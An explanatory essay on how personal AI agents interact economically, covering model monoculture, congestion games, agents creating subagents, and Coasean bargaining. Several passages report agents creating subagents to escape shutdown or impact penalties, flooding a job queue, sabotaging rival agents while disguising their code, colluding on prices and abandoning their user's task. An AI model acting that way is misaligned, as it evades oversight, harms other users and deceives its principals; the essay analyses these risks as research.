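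Copies of the same language model match each other's choices more often than people do. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 models open-ended questions, such as naming a city. When pairs earned a reward for giving the same answer, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time and two people 31%. When pairs earned a reward for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 3.5%. In both tasks, pairs of different models matched less often than copies did. Similarity therefore helps when agents need a common convention, such as which side of the road to pull over to, and does harm when they need to make different choices.

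Agents that make similar choices can get worse outcomes even when any one of them could do better by choosing differently. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 Mini choose between two roads every day. Each road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so an even split takes everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would see it and switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

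Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. The agents were serving their owners badly. Turning on reasoning cut the average to between 70 and 75 minutes, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. The warning slowed agents running two other companies' models much less, by about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

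Groups of 20 people who saw the same warning averaged 62 minutes. Some usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, and these habits roughly balanced out. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80. With 5 agents and 15 people, both averaged about 61 minutes. An agent that works well for its owner can therefore become a disadvantage once many others use the same model.

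Agents can also behave differently because they have different information. Ezaki and colleagues tested groups of 20 copies of GPT-5.4 Mini, giving some agents the warning and the rest plain travel times. The average travel time was 71 minutes when no agent got the warning, 65 when 5 did, and 95 when all 20 did.

### Seven small models and a scarce resource

Diversity did not always help in Johnson's March 2026 study of agents that run on devices such as phones and medical monitors. Seven agents, using small language models from three families, repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource that could serve one to six agents at a time. An agent gained a point if it used the resource when demand was within capacity, or held back when demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. Each agent's model predicted demand from recent totals, and the agent tended either to follow the prediction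 or to act against it.

When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, agents that chose by coin flips weighted to match its capacity caused the fewest overloads. Identical agents that learned from their results caused the most, because they could all make the same choice at once. Learning agents that ran different models fell in between. They almost never overloaded the resource when it could serve well over half the agents.

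Johnson also let agents join groups with similar tendencies. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one on its own. Grouping reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when the resource could serve two agents, because at most three agents moved together. It slightly increased overload when there was plenty of capacity. Johnson programmed the rules for joining and leaving groups, and left open whether real devices would form groups without such rules.

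Johnson set the odds of the coin flips using the resource's capacity, which the other agents never learned. This gave the coin flips an unfair advantage, so the result may reflect the value of knowing the capacity as much as the danger of sophisticated agents.

The study also found that some individuals did very well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded 91.5% of the time, yet agents in groups that acted on their predictions won 84.2% of rounds. They won mostly by correctly staying away, because an agent that uses the resource wins only if there is no overload, which was the case in at most 8.5% of rounds. Even the winners therefore got little use out of the resource.

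Mori and Johnson make the clearest claim that more capable models do worse, based on a similar game with commercial models. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused overload in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% if each agent flipped a coin. They acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities they gave the agents, so model size may not explain the gap.

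Agents told to maximise their own score are also better compared with an equilibrium, where none can gain by changing how often it uses the resource, than with coin flips. If all four agents use the same odds, each uses the resource about 65% of the time in equilibrium, and overload occurs in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as this, and only the larger ones did worse.

Instructions affected overload more than model size did. When three agents shared a resource with room for one, those told to be cautious overloaded it in 25% of rounds, and those told to be optimistic did so in 89%. But caution is hard to sustain when the agents have different owners. If two cautious agents each use the resource a third of the time, the remaining agent wins 44% of rounds by always using it and 11% by always holding back, so its owner does better by having it always use the resource.

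## Why an agent might create subagents

Suppose a booking service allows one request per agent. If Ana's agent can set up nine more agents, each with its own account, she can send ten requests instead of one. The nine are subagents, which are agents that a personal agent creates or directs to serve its own task. Many AI products already create subagents because their designers wanted them to. In instrumental subagent creation, by contrast, an agent creates subagents because they would help with almost any goal, even though its owner never asked for them.

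### Helpers, copies and hired agents

Designers often build agents to split a job, such as finding a plumber, among subagents. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small language models, a formula scores a request's complexity, and the agent creates subagents if the score reaches a set threshold. A depth limit stops subagents from creating further layers indefinitely. This is ordinary task splitting, because people decided in advance when the agent should create subagents.

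The line is less clear in *OpenSage* (2026), which gives a parent agent a tool for creating subagents and lets it choose when to use the tool. The subagents can also create others. Still, the designers wanted agents to create subagents. Creation is instrumental when the reason comes from the agent's goal alone, for example if Ana's agent registers nine extra callers because plumbers ration their time by caller. A rough test is whether the agent would have the same reason if neither its owner nor its designer had thought about subagents.

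A subagent also differs from a full copy, which has the same goal and abilities as the original and could replace it. A subagent usually gets one piece of the job and its own instructions.

Ana's agent could instead hire someone else's agent. The essay *Cores and Seams* compares this choice to the one the economist Ronald Coase described for companies, which grow until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it on the market. It predicts that agents will hire outsiders when their work is easy to check and keep work in-house when trust is hard to establish. A hired agent's owner wants a share of the gains. A subagent works only for Ana, so in the agent-choice game it is part of her move rather than a new player.

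### Why almost any goal might call for more agents

The idea goes back to a 2008 lecture, *AGI-08 Talk*, in which Omohundro (2009) argued that a sufficiently powerful robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, acquire resources and copy itself onto other machines, because each of these would help it play more chess. The same reasoning would apply to nearly any other goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an intermediate goal instrumentally convergent if achieving it would improve an agent's chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Creating subagents is not on the list, but subagents can help an agent gather resources or keep a project going after the agent itself has stopped. An agent can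 have reason to create them without having anything like an urge to do so. Bostrom's example is that most people have good reason to fill out their tax returns but no "drive" to do it.

Whether the thesis holds in general is disputed. The philosopher Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to argue that we shouldn't consider an agent with randomly selected desires more likely than not to choose to acquire resources. But personal agents don't have random desires. They work for owners who want appointments, bargains and jobs that other people also want, so the case for subagents requires only that more agents help with tasks like these.

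Bostrom mostly has in mind a single superintelligent system without serious rivals, and he says that competition between agents of similar power complicates the argument in ways we don't fully understand. Personal agents face this kind of competition. Depending on the task and the rules, rivals can make subagents pointless or much more attractive.

### Extra hands and narrower jobs

The most innocent reasons for an agent to create subagents are parallel work and specialisation. Ten subagents can wait on hold with ten plumbers at once, and a subagent that only compares prices may do that job better than a generalist. Creating subagents for these reasons harms no one else unless the extra work uses up something scarce, such as the plumbers' time.

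The evidence on how much groups of agents help comes from researchers and companies that ran all the agents themselves, not from personal agents. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to look. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Agents working separately, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

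The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens, against 3 for the separate agents. This overstates the group's advantage, because about half its findings came from parts of the projects that the separate agents had not been told to search. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods found more than either alone. The group's members also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

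Groups did much worse when their members' work had to fit together. Anthropic had between 10 and 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and every version was bad. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the proposed code changes made it into the finished program. In groups of 80, two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each proposed around 900 changes and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

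Dividing information among agents can also lead to worse decisions. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four had favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent had pointed to the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If Ana's agent sends one subagent to read reviews and another to check licences, it could miss a decisive fact that only one of them found.

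A parent agent must also judge which of its subagents' reports to believe. Anthropic tested this with an agent that chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the lies became frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Nobody had told the agents that a scout might be unreliable, and a warning might have helped.

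Other studies find limits to useful group size. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises and then falls as agents join a group, while token use grows with the square of their number, so ten agents would use about four times as many tokens as five. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that groups that kept improving with size on a short programming test behaved quite differently on long interactive tasks, where coordination overhead and the spread of errors dominated.

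A single agent can provide some of the benefits of a group. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills could come close to a group's performance with far fewer tokens, until the library contained too many easily confused skills. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), a software engineer drawing on one incident, argues that the reason to use subagents in long projects is to keep details out of the main agent's working memory, rather than to save time.

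Some practical evidence supports specialisation. Early versions of the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gave subagents the same tools as the main agent. Limiting each one to the tools for its role made it more focused and efficient. Each subagent also has its own limit on steps, so it can't run forever.

An agent that wanted subagents only to help with its work would therefore probably create just a few. Finding Ana a plumber is a small job, and 20 quotes fit easily in one agent's working memory. Creating many subagents makes more sense when they can do something that no single agent could, however capable.

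### Getting round a limit

One reason an agent might create subagents is to escape a rule that binds only the agent itself. In an early example, Omohundro suggests that if designers gave a system an aversion to changing its own code, it might build "proxy agents" to run the changed code instead.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examine the same problem for an agent with a shutdown button. A capable agent could disable the button, talk its programmers out of pressing it, or build new agents that have no button. They therefore require that an agent have no reason to create subagents or successors unless those also obey shutdown commands. They found no design that met all their requirements. They also doubt that penalties would be enough, because an agent that still gains from avoiding control has a reason to look for a way to do so that the penalty does not cover.

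In everyday cases, subagents can keep working after their parent agent stops, even if no agent resists being stopped. Ana's sister fixes the sink, and Ana tells her agent to stop looking for a plumber. It stops, but the three subagents it created keep contacting plumbers because no one told them to stop.

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives a more precise example. A robot moves around a grid and earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. To stop it from gaining too much power, its designers subtract a penalty whenever it is better placed to press a red button than it was at the start. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take a long detour.

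The robot can also assemble a second robot from parts lying nearby. The second robot takes the short route, and no penalty applies, because the formula measures only how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, and the first robot hasn't moved. The trick works only if the first robot gives up some control over the second. If the second robot would obey a shout of "go south!", the first could get the red button pressed almost at once, and the penalty would apply. The summary tables in Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* show that subagents can help an agent get around a penalty for gaining power, but not a penalty for losing it.

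A spending limit on Ana's agent has the same gap if each subagent has its own limit. To close that gap, the rule has to cover whatever the agent sets in motion, and Armstrong thinks it is hard to define in advance what counts as a subagent. In his example, the subagent could be a boulder that the robot sends rolling towards the blue button.

Giving up control can also be useful in bargaining. When Ana and Ben negotiated over the piano, Ana's stubborn agent gained her little if she could overrule it from her phone. Her agent could prevent this by handing the sale to a subagent that refuses any gain below 80 and takes no further messages from Ana or her agent. Omohundro and Bostrom both mention a related tactic, in which an agent openly changes its own goals so that others believe its threats or promises.

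The commitment works only if Ben's agent believes it, and a subagent created a minute ago has no reputation to make it credible. If both sides commit through subagents, the stand-off over the piano returns.

An agent might also create subagents to blur responsibility, though this motive is more speculative. In the dice experiments, people cheated more when they could set a goal and leave the method to a machine, and a subagent adds another step between the owner's request and the harmful act. For example, Ana asks for an early appointment, her agent passes on "get the earliest slot", and a subagent floods the clinic with requests. The clinic may not be able to tell whose subagent it was. The experiments didn't include subagents, so they don't show that the extra step makes people or agents behave worse.

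### A prize shared by headcount

Subagents are most tempting where a rule counts heads. Suppose a clinic shares out cancelled appointments at random among the agents on its waiting list. The appointments are worth 1 in total, and each of 10 owners can put as many subagents on the list as they like, at a cost of 0.01 each. An owner with *k* subagents on a list of *K* can expect

*k*/*K* − 0.01*k*.

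| Subagents per rival | Ana's subagents | Ana's share | Ana's cost | Ana's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 21 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.2% | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If everyone else has one subagent, Ana does best with 21. Her rivals then have reason to add more too. An extra subagent raises an owner's share at a rate of (*K* − *k*)/*K*², so owners keep adding them until that rate falls to the cost. With *n* owners who each pay *c* per subagent, this happens when each has

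*k* = (*n* − 1)/(*n*²*c*).

With 10 owners and a cost of 0.01 per subagent, each owner runs 9 subagents in equilibrium. Each still gets a tenth of the appointments, but the 90 subagents together cost 0.9, or 90% of the prize. If every owner ran only one subagent, each would keep 0.09 instead of 0.01, but an owner who cut back to one alone would keep only 0.002. This is a defection equilibrium, but it differs from the booking game, where grabbing is the best choice whatever the others do. Here, the best number of subagents depends on how many the others run.

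Making subagents cheaper doesn't reduce the waste. At a cost of 0.001 each, every owner would create 90 subagents, and the owners would still spend 0.9 in total. Together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, where *n* is the number of owners competing. A single owner would need just one subagent to take the whole prize. In this case, then, the incentive to create more comes entirely from rivalry, which is one answer to Bostrom's question about competing agents.

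The coordination costs that keep useful teams small do little to limit the number of subagents that only hold places on a waiting list, because those subagents don't need to talk to one another. If these costs did apply, they would limit the damage. With a cost of 0.01*k*² for *k* subagents, in line with the finding that token use grows with the square of group size, each owner would create only 2 and the group would spend 40% of the prize.

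Repeated play helps less here than it did with Ana's and Ben's bookings. Suppose all 10 owners use one subagent each until somebody uses more, and then everyone uses 9. If Ana is the first to use more, she gains 0.40 once and loses 0.08 in every later round, so restraint lasts only if she expects at least five more rounds, compared with one in the booking game. The other owners would also have to notice that she had used more, which is difficult if her 21 subagents look like 21 different people.

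A few large providers could reduce the waste. Suppose two providers each served five of the owners and chose the number of subagents that maximised their own users' total gain. Each would create 25 subagents, or five per owner, and half the prize would remain.

In the model, subagents only redistribute a fixed prize. If in practice they also find appointments that would have gone unused, some of the spending on them is worthwhile. Extra subagents would bring no advantage if the clinic ranked patients by medical need, or if it could limit each person to one place however many agents they ran.

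### Several names for one bidder

Even a carefully designed rule can reward people for using extra identities. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies auctions in which people can bid on combinations of goods. A false-name bid is one that a bidder submits under an additional identity, such as a second email address.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction gives the goods to whoever values them most, according to the bids, and charges each winner the loss that their presence causes the other bidders. If each bidder uses only one name, bidding honestly is the best strategy whatever the others do. Suppose two theatre tickets are for sale. Each is worth 4 to Ana, so the pair is worth 8 to her. Ben wants both or neither, and bids 6 for the pair.

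| | Ana uses one name | Ana uses two names |
|---|---|---|
| **Bids** | 8 for both tickets | 4 for one ticket under each name |
| **Loss caused to other bidders** | 6 | 2 by each name |
| **Total payment** | 6 | 4 |
| **Ana's gain** | 2 | 4 |

If Ana bids under one name, she pays 6, the value of the tickets to Ben. If she uses two names, the auction calculates a separate payment for each. Ben would have won the pair with his bid of 6 if Ana had not bid under the first name. But the auction counts her second name as another bidder, who gets a ticket worth 4, so the loss to others appears to be only 2, and the first name pays that amount. The second name also pays 2 by the same calculation, so Ana pays 4 in total and the seller receives 2 less than if she had used one name.

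Ana's agent could also exaggerate by bidding 6 under each name. Neither name would then appear to make the other bidders worse off, because the other name alone would match Ben's bid, so Ana would pay nothing. This would work even if the tickets were worth only 2 each to her, in which case she would get a pair that she values at 4 and Ben values at 6. Exaggerating is risky, though, because if Ben had bid 10, the two names would have paid 8 in total.

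Yokoo and colleagues proved that no combinatorial auction can always give the goods to those who value them most and also make honest bidding under one name everyone's best strategy. They also identified cases where the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction is safe, such as the sale of identical items when each additional item is worth no more to a bidder than the last. Ben's all-or-nothing bid does not meet that condition.

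Designers can give up some efficiency to protect against false names. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes an auction in which bidders never gain by using false names, although the goods may not go to those who value them most. In simulations it still did better than always selling everything as one bundle. Later papers that build on work by Yokoo and colleagues study the same problem in voting and in school choice, where the false identities are fictitious students.

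Few people bid for combinations of goods, so the auction matters less than how easy it is to use a second identity. Yokoo and colleagues considered it easier to use false names than to collude because an email address is cheap. A person still needs time and attention to run several convincing identities, but subagents could do that work.

Subagents that sell under different names can also mislead buyers. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. Even without a private channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. A seller who ran several shops through subagents might not need to tell them to collude, and customers who saw several shops would wrongly think they had a choice of sellers.

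### Programs that nobody asked for

Some of Anthropic's agents created helpers without being asked, though the helpers were simple programs, not AI agents. In one experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that submitted requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Their incentive resembled the one in the waiting-list model, but they multiplied their requests rather than their identities.

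A second experiment gave three agents conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon began to sabotage one another, some by writing scripts that repeatedly found and shut down a rival's processes, and some by disguising their own code as a rival's. Like Armstrong's boulder, such a script needs no intelligence to keep serving its maker's goal. The disguises show that agents sometimes hide who is responsible, at least when they think they are under attack.

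METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents run by a single developer had joined a common effort that nobody had approved. None of these cases involved personal agents or showed an agent creating subagents to win its owner a larger share. They do make it more plausible that an agent would do so if it had the tools and if the rules rewarded it.

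More capable models did not always escalate. In the experiment with conflicting instructions, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after a lockout that the agents later reversed. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. This was a sensible way to end the fight because the agents all had the same deployer. If the three agents had belonged to different people, two of them would have given up their owners' tasks and got nothing in return.

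## Bargaining between agents as a route to coordination

Agents with different owners could settle their conflicts more easily if the owner who gains paid the owner who gives way. In the booking example, Ben gains 1 when his agent grabs, and Ana loses 2. If she pays him 1.5 to have his agent hold back, both end up 0.5 better off. Ronald Coase made the general argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If bargaining takes no time, effort or money and everyone knows who holds which rights, people will make every deal that benefits both sides, whoever held the right to begin with.

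Suppose a delivery truck can save $6 by cutting through Ana's street, where its fumes do 50 cents' worth of harm to each of 20 households, or $10 in total. If the households have a right to clean air, the driver would have to pay them at least $10 to cut through, so he goes round. If the driver has a right to use the street, the households can pay him $8 to go round. The truck stays away in both cases, and the right only affects who bears the cost of the detour. If cutting through saved $15, the truck would come through in both cases.

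Coase knew that real bargaining is expensive. Keeping the truck away creates a gain of $4, but if each of the 20 households spends a dollar's worth of time negotiating, the bargaining costs $20 and no deal is made. If an agent could negotiate for 5 cents per household, the cost would be $1 and the deal would be worth making.

### Krier's version for personal agents

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, applied this argument to AI agents in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences in detail and can negotiate with millions of others. If Ana's child has asthma, her agent quotes a high price for driving a diesel truck down her street. The truck's agent either pays or chooses another route, whichever costs less. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop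 the price to zero or even pay to clear the way.

In another of Krier's examples, a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area. Today the outcome depends on who has more influence over the planning authority. In his version, the developer's agent has to find a price that every homeowner will accept. The building goes up only if the developer values the site more than the homeowners value the view, and if it does, the developer pays them.

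Krier doesn't think bargaining can replace the state. He wants courts to enforce the deals and governments to ban things that nobody should be able to buy, such as the means to start a pandemic. For everything else, the argument relies on five premises:

1. Agents know what their owners want.
2. Bargaining costs almost nothing.
3. Rights are clear, and someone enforces the deals.
4. Private information doesn't prevent worthwhile deals.
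5. Everyone affected has an agent in the negotiation, on comparable terms.

### Do agents know what their owners want?

Ana's agent needs to know how much she minds diesel fumes to put a sensible price on them. Hadfield and Koh object that we can't be sure what an AI agent is optimising, even though language models often behave like the consumers in economics textbooks.

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) defines the error as the difference between the agent's objective and its owner's welfare. When an agent delegates to subagents, the errors at each step add up. If Ana's agent undervalues the harm to her by 20 cents and its subagent then adds 30 cents, they quote a price that is 10 cents too high. A classic theorem in economics states that competitive markets are efficient under certain conditions. Perrier shows that the theorem can still hold when agents trade for people, but only if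 the owners' accounts include the cost of such errors.

Agents can already guess simple preferences fairly well, though they still often get them wrong. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared two ways of telling an AI about a person's attitude to risk. An AI that saw the person's earlier choices matched 74% of their later ones, and an AI that read their written instructions matched 71%. The person's choices on two well-chosen questions were enough to equal the accuracy of written instructions.

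Written descriptions may be more useful when there are many options. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 online workers to describe the tasks they liked and then rank 50 tasks. Most people sorted their favourites and left the rest in the random order they had appeared in. A language model used each person's description to score all 50 tasks.

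The researchers then simulated markets in which each worker could get only one task, and assigned tasks by three methods. The first used the model's scores. The second let workers pick in random order, using their own rankings. In the third, each worker applied for a single task and risked getting nothing. Two days later, 704 of the workers returned and chose between the results without knowing which method had produced them. They tended to prefer the result of the single application when few people wanted the same tasks, and the results of the other two methods when many did.

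The model's scores were good enough to use in a crowded market, but the workers' own partial rankings also did well there. The study's simulations show larger gains from using the scores, but Rusak and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations measure those gains with the same scores. In a newer version of the study, described on Strange Loop Canon, people ranked between 10 and 100 options. Their effort levelled off as the list grew, while the model could score each additional option at almost no cost.

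The theoretical case against relying on agents is strongest when preferences are complicated. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) models a person as a point in a space with one dimension per personality trait, and assumes that people want a partner close to themselves. A platform represents each person with an AI clone that has a random error on every trait, and matches people whose clones are closest. Liang proves that meeting some finite number of people in person gives a better expected match than the platform, even if the platform can search an unlimited number of clones. With enough traits, meeting two people is sufficient.

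With only one trait, running from −1 to 1, if someone in the middle meets *m* random people, the closest is on average 1/(*m* + 1) away. If the clones' errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, two people whose clones match perfectly are still about 0.225 apart on average. Meeting four people gives an average of 0.2, which is better than an unlimited search of clones. If the errors are half as large, it takes eight meetings to do better than that search.

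The result for many traits is less impressive than it sounds, because meeting two people hardly helps either. With 50 traits, a random person is on average 0.980 away, and the closer of two is on average 0.971 away. Liang's model also keeps the error on each trait fixed as traits are added, while people's differences on each trait shrink, so the errors eventually become much larger than the differences. If the error stayed at half the typical difference, an unlimited search would find someone about 0.7 away, far closer than two meetings would. But with 50 traits, only about one person in 55 million is within 0.7, so a real platform would rarely find one.

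Liang's result matters more for choosing a partner or a therapist than for pricing a truck's fumes. Shahidi and colleagues similarly distinguish selling a house, where the owner mainly cares about price and speed, from buying one, where dozens of things matter. They expect people to adopt agents sooner for simpler decisions.

It is also unfair to expect an agent to know preferences that its owner has never worked out. *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild's comment on the paper by Shahidi and colleagues, argues that researchers should compare agents with real people making the same decisions, not with an all-knowing ideal. Most of us couldn't say what a quiet street is worth to us, and an agent that asked a few good questions might decide better than we would on our own.

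### Is bargaining nearly free?

Krier suggests that a negotiation costing $10,000 in legal fees today might one day cost pennies in computing. That may be true of one negotiation between two parties, but the number of possible negotiations grows much faster than the number of people.

Imas and Krishnan tested this in the barter experiment that preceded their simulation of contractors. Each agent started with one good, could take one action per round, and succeeded if it obtained a different target good. Bartering worked with very few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half succeeded.

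Two agents can barter directly only if each wants what the other has. If wants are spread at random, the agent that has what Ana wants will want her good only one time in 7 in a group of 8 agents, and one time in 11 in a group of 12. If it doesn't, she needs a chain of swaps.

A central planner improved the results slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs helped less than Imas and Krishnan had hoped, and the agents never used the IOUs as money, although they described this as sensible in conversation. Success rose to 100% only when the researchers set up an exchange with money, where agents could post bids and offers. In the run with 8 agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

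Everyone got what they wanted on the exchange, so some set of swaps could have satisfied everyone without money. An ordinary program with a list of what everyone had and wanted could have found those swaps almost instantly. The failures are therefore better evidence about those language models and the rules of the experiment than about any limit on what agents could do. Conditions on the exchange were also unusually easy, since prices were fixed and no one was short of cash. Still, the experiment weakens the case that cheap computation alone will produce a working market.

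*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) also favours designing rules over relying on agents to negotiate individually. It reports that established matching rules produced stable and efficient results among language-model agents, largely as theory predicts. Krier's truck example is closer to the exchange than to barter, because each street has a quoted price that the truck's agent only has to read. His developer, who needs every homeowner's agreement, has a much harder problem.

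Making something easier can also remove useful information. A reader commenting on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's website objected that the effort of making a deal often shows how much someone wants it. Wiles and Horton found this in a large field experiment, described in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*. Employers who were offered an AI-drafted job advert were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches did not rise. The extra jobs came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and their vaguer adverts wasted applicants' time.

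Prices can replace some of the lost information. If Ana's agent has to put down a deposit before opening talks, the other side knows she is serious. But the deposit brings back part of the difficulty of negotiating that the agent was supposed to remove, and it is hardest on people with little money.

### Who holds the rights, and who enforces the deals?

Before a street's residents and a truck driver can bargain over the truck's pollution, they have to know whether the residents have a right to clean air or the driver has a right to pass. Krier accepts that agents can't settle this. He would start from existing law and let democratic politics decide any changes to it.

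The choice of who holds the right can affect whether the truck comes through, as well as who pays. In the simple version of Coase's argument, the truck stays away either way, but that assumes the residents can afford to pay. If the driver holds the right and the residents can't raise the $6 the driver would need, the truck comes through. If the residents had a right to clean air, they could refuse any offer below $10. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct this tendency or respect it.

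When the driver holds the right, the residents also face a version of the public goods game, because a household benefits from the detour whether or not it pays. Households are still tempted to free-ride even when their agents can negotiate easily. For example, Ana's agent can say, truthfully or not, that she hardly notices the fumes.

Enforcing a small deal has to cost less than the deal is worth, and nobody will sue over a 50-cent clean-air fee. Krier suggests reputation systems and automatic escrow, where a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised. This seems workable for a payment triggered by a truck's location, but it is harder when the promise is to be quiet or considerate, because someone has to judge whether the owner kept it. Agents might also bind each other through their code, but that raises separate problems. Another reader on the Cosmos Institute's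 site worried that people with more powerful agents could cheat any payment system.

Enforcement is hardest when one party controls the enforcer. Daron Acemoglu raised this problem in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) as an objection to applying Coase's argument to politics. Suppose a ruler takes $10 million a year from a country by blocking reforms that would bring its citizens $30 million. The citizens could pay him $15 million a year to allow the reforms, and everyone would gain. But he could take the money and still block the reforms if he kept his power, and the citizens could stop paying if he gave it up. No court can hold both sides to the deal, so neither can trust the other and the deal fails.

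Krier concedes that this is difficult. He hopes that public records of agents' deals would make it more embarrassing for a government to seize what people own, and that automated audits would catch corruption. Those measures would help where courts and elections already restrain politicians, but would do little against a government that can switch off the audits. Such a government might even use a detailed record of what everyone values to decide what to take.

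The same difficulty could arise on a smaller scale between owners and the company that runs the marketplace for their agents. If the company can rewrite its rules once people depend on it, owners can rely on its earlier promises about fees or privacy only to the extent that the law or competition forces the company to keep them.

### What if each side hides its true price?

Even with perfect enforcement and free communication, people have a reason to hide how much they want a deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that this can make some loss unavoidable. Suppose one buyer and one seller each know only their own value for an item, and the possible values overlap. If both can walk away and no outsider adds money, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

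When Ana and Ben negotiated over the piano earlier, both knew that it was worth $200 to her and $300 to him. Suppose instead that each knows only their own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $400.

A procedure could remove the incentive to lie by charging Ben, the buyer, Ana's value and paying Ana, the seller, Ben's value, since neither could then change their own price by misreporting. But if Ana's value were $200 and Ben's were $300, Ben would pay $200 and Ana would receive $300, so somebody else would have to supply the other $100. Across all possible values, the average subsidy would be as large as the average gain from trade.

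Without a subsidy, Ana has to ask for more than the piano is worth to her, and Ben has to bid less than it is worth to him. In one simple procedure, each submits a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if his is at least as high as hers. In the standard equilibrium, over the range where trade is possible, Ana asks for two thirds of her value plus $100, and Ben bids two thirds of his value plus $33. If the piano is worth $200 to her and $280 to him, she asks for $233 and he bids $220. They don't trade, although a sale would have gained them $80 between them.

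In this equilibrium they trade only when Ben's value is at least $100 above Ana's. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that with evenly spread values, no other procedure can do better on average. If both values lie between 0 and 1, as in their original example, a gap of *d* in Ben's favour has density 1 − *d*, so the expected gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) over the gaps at which they trade. The expected gain is 1/6 if they trade whenever Ben's value is higher, and 9/64 if they trade only when the gap is at least 1/4.

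| | Trade whenever Ben values it more | Best procedure without a subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap needed for a sale** | Any | At least 1/4 |
| **Chance of a sale** | 50% | 28% |
| **Expected gain, values from 0 to 1** | 1/6 | 9/64 |
| **Expected gain on the piano** | $66.67 | $56.25 |

The best procedure therefore captures about 84% of the possible gains. It misses 44% of the worthwhile sales, but those are the ones with the least to gain. The theorem thus rules out perfect bargaining between two people but still allows a good result. Agents that bluff aggressively or refuse to make concessions will fall below this maximum.

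Faster or smarter agents can't avoid the loss the theorem describes, because it comes from what each side doesn't know. Agents could help if they could prove their owners' values, perhaps by letting a neutral program inspect what each owner had told them. But this would work only if Ana couldn't give her agent a false value. Competition also helps, since a seller who asks too much loses the buyer to someone else. The theorem applies most directly to deals without alternatives, such as one between a developer and the people who live next to the site.

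### Holdouts, bargaining clubs and self-assessed taxes

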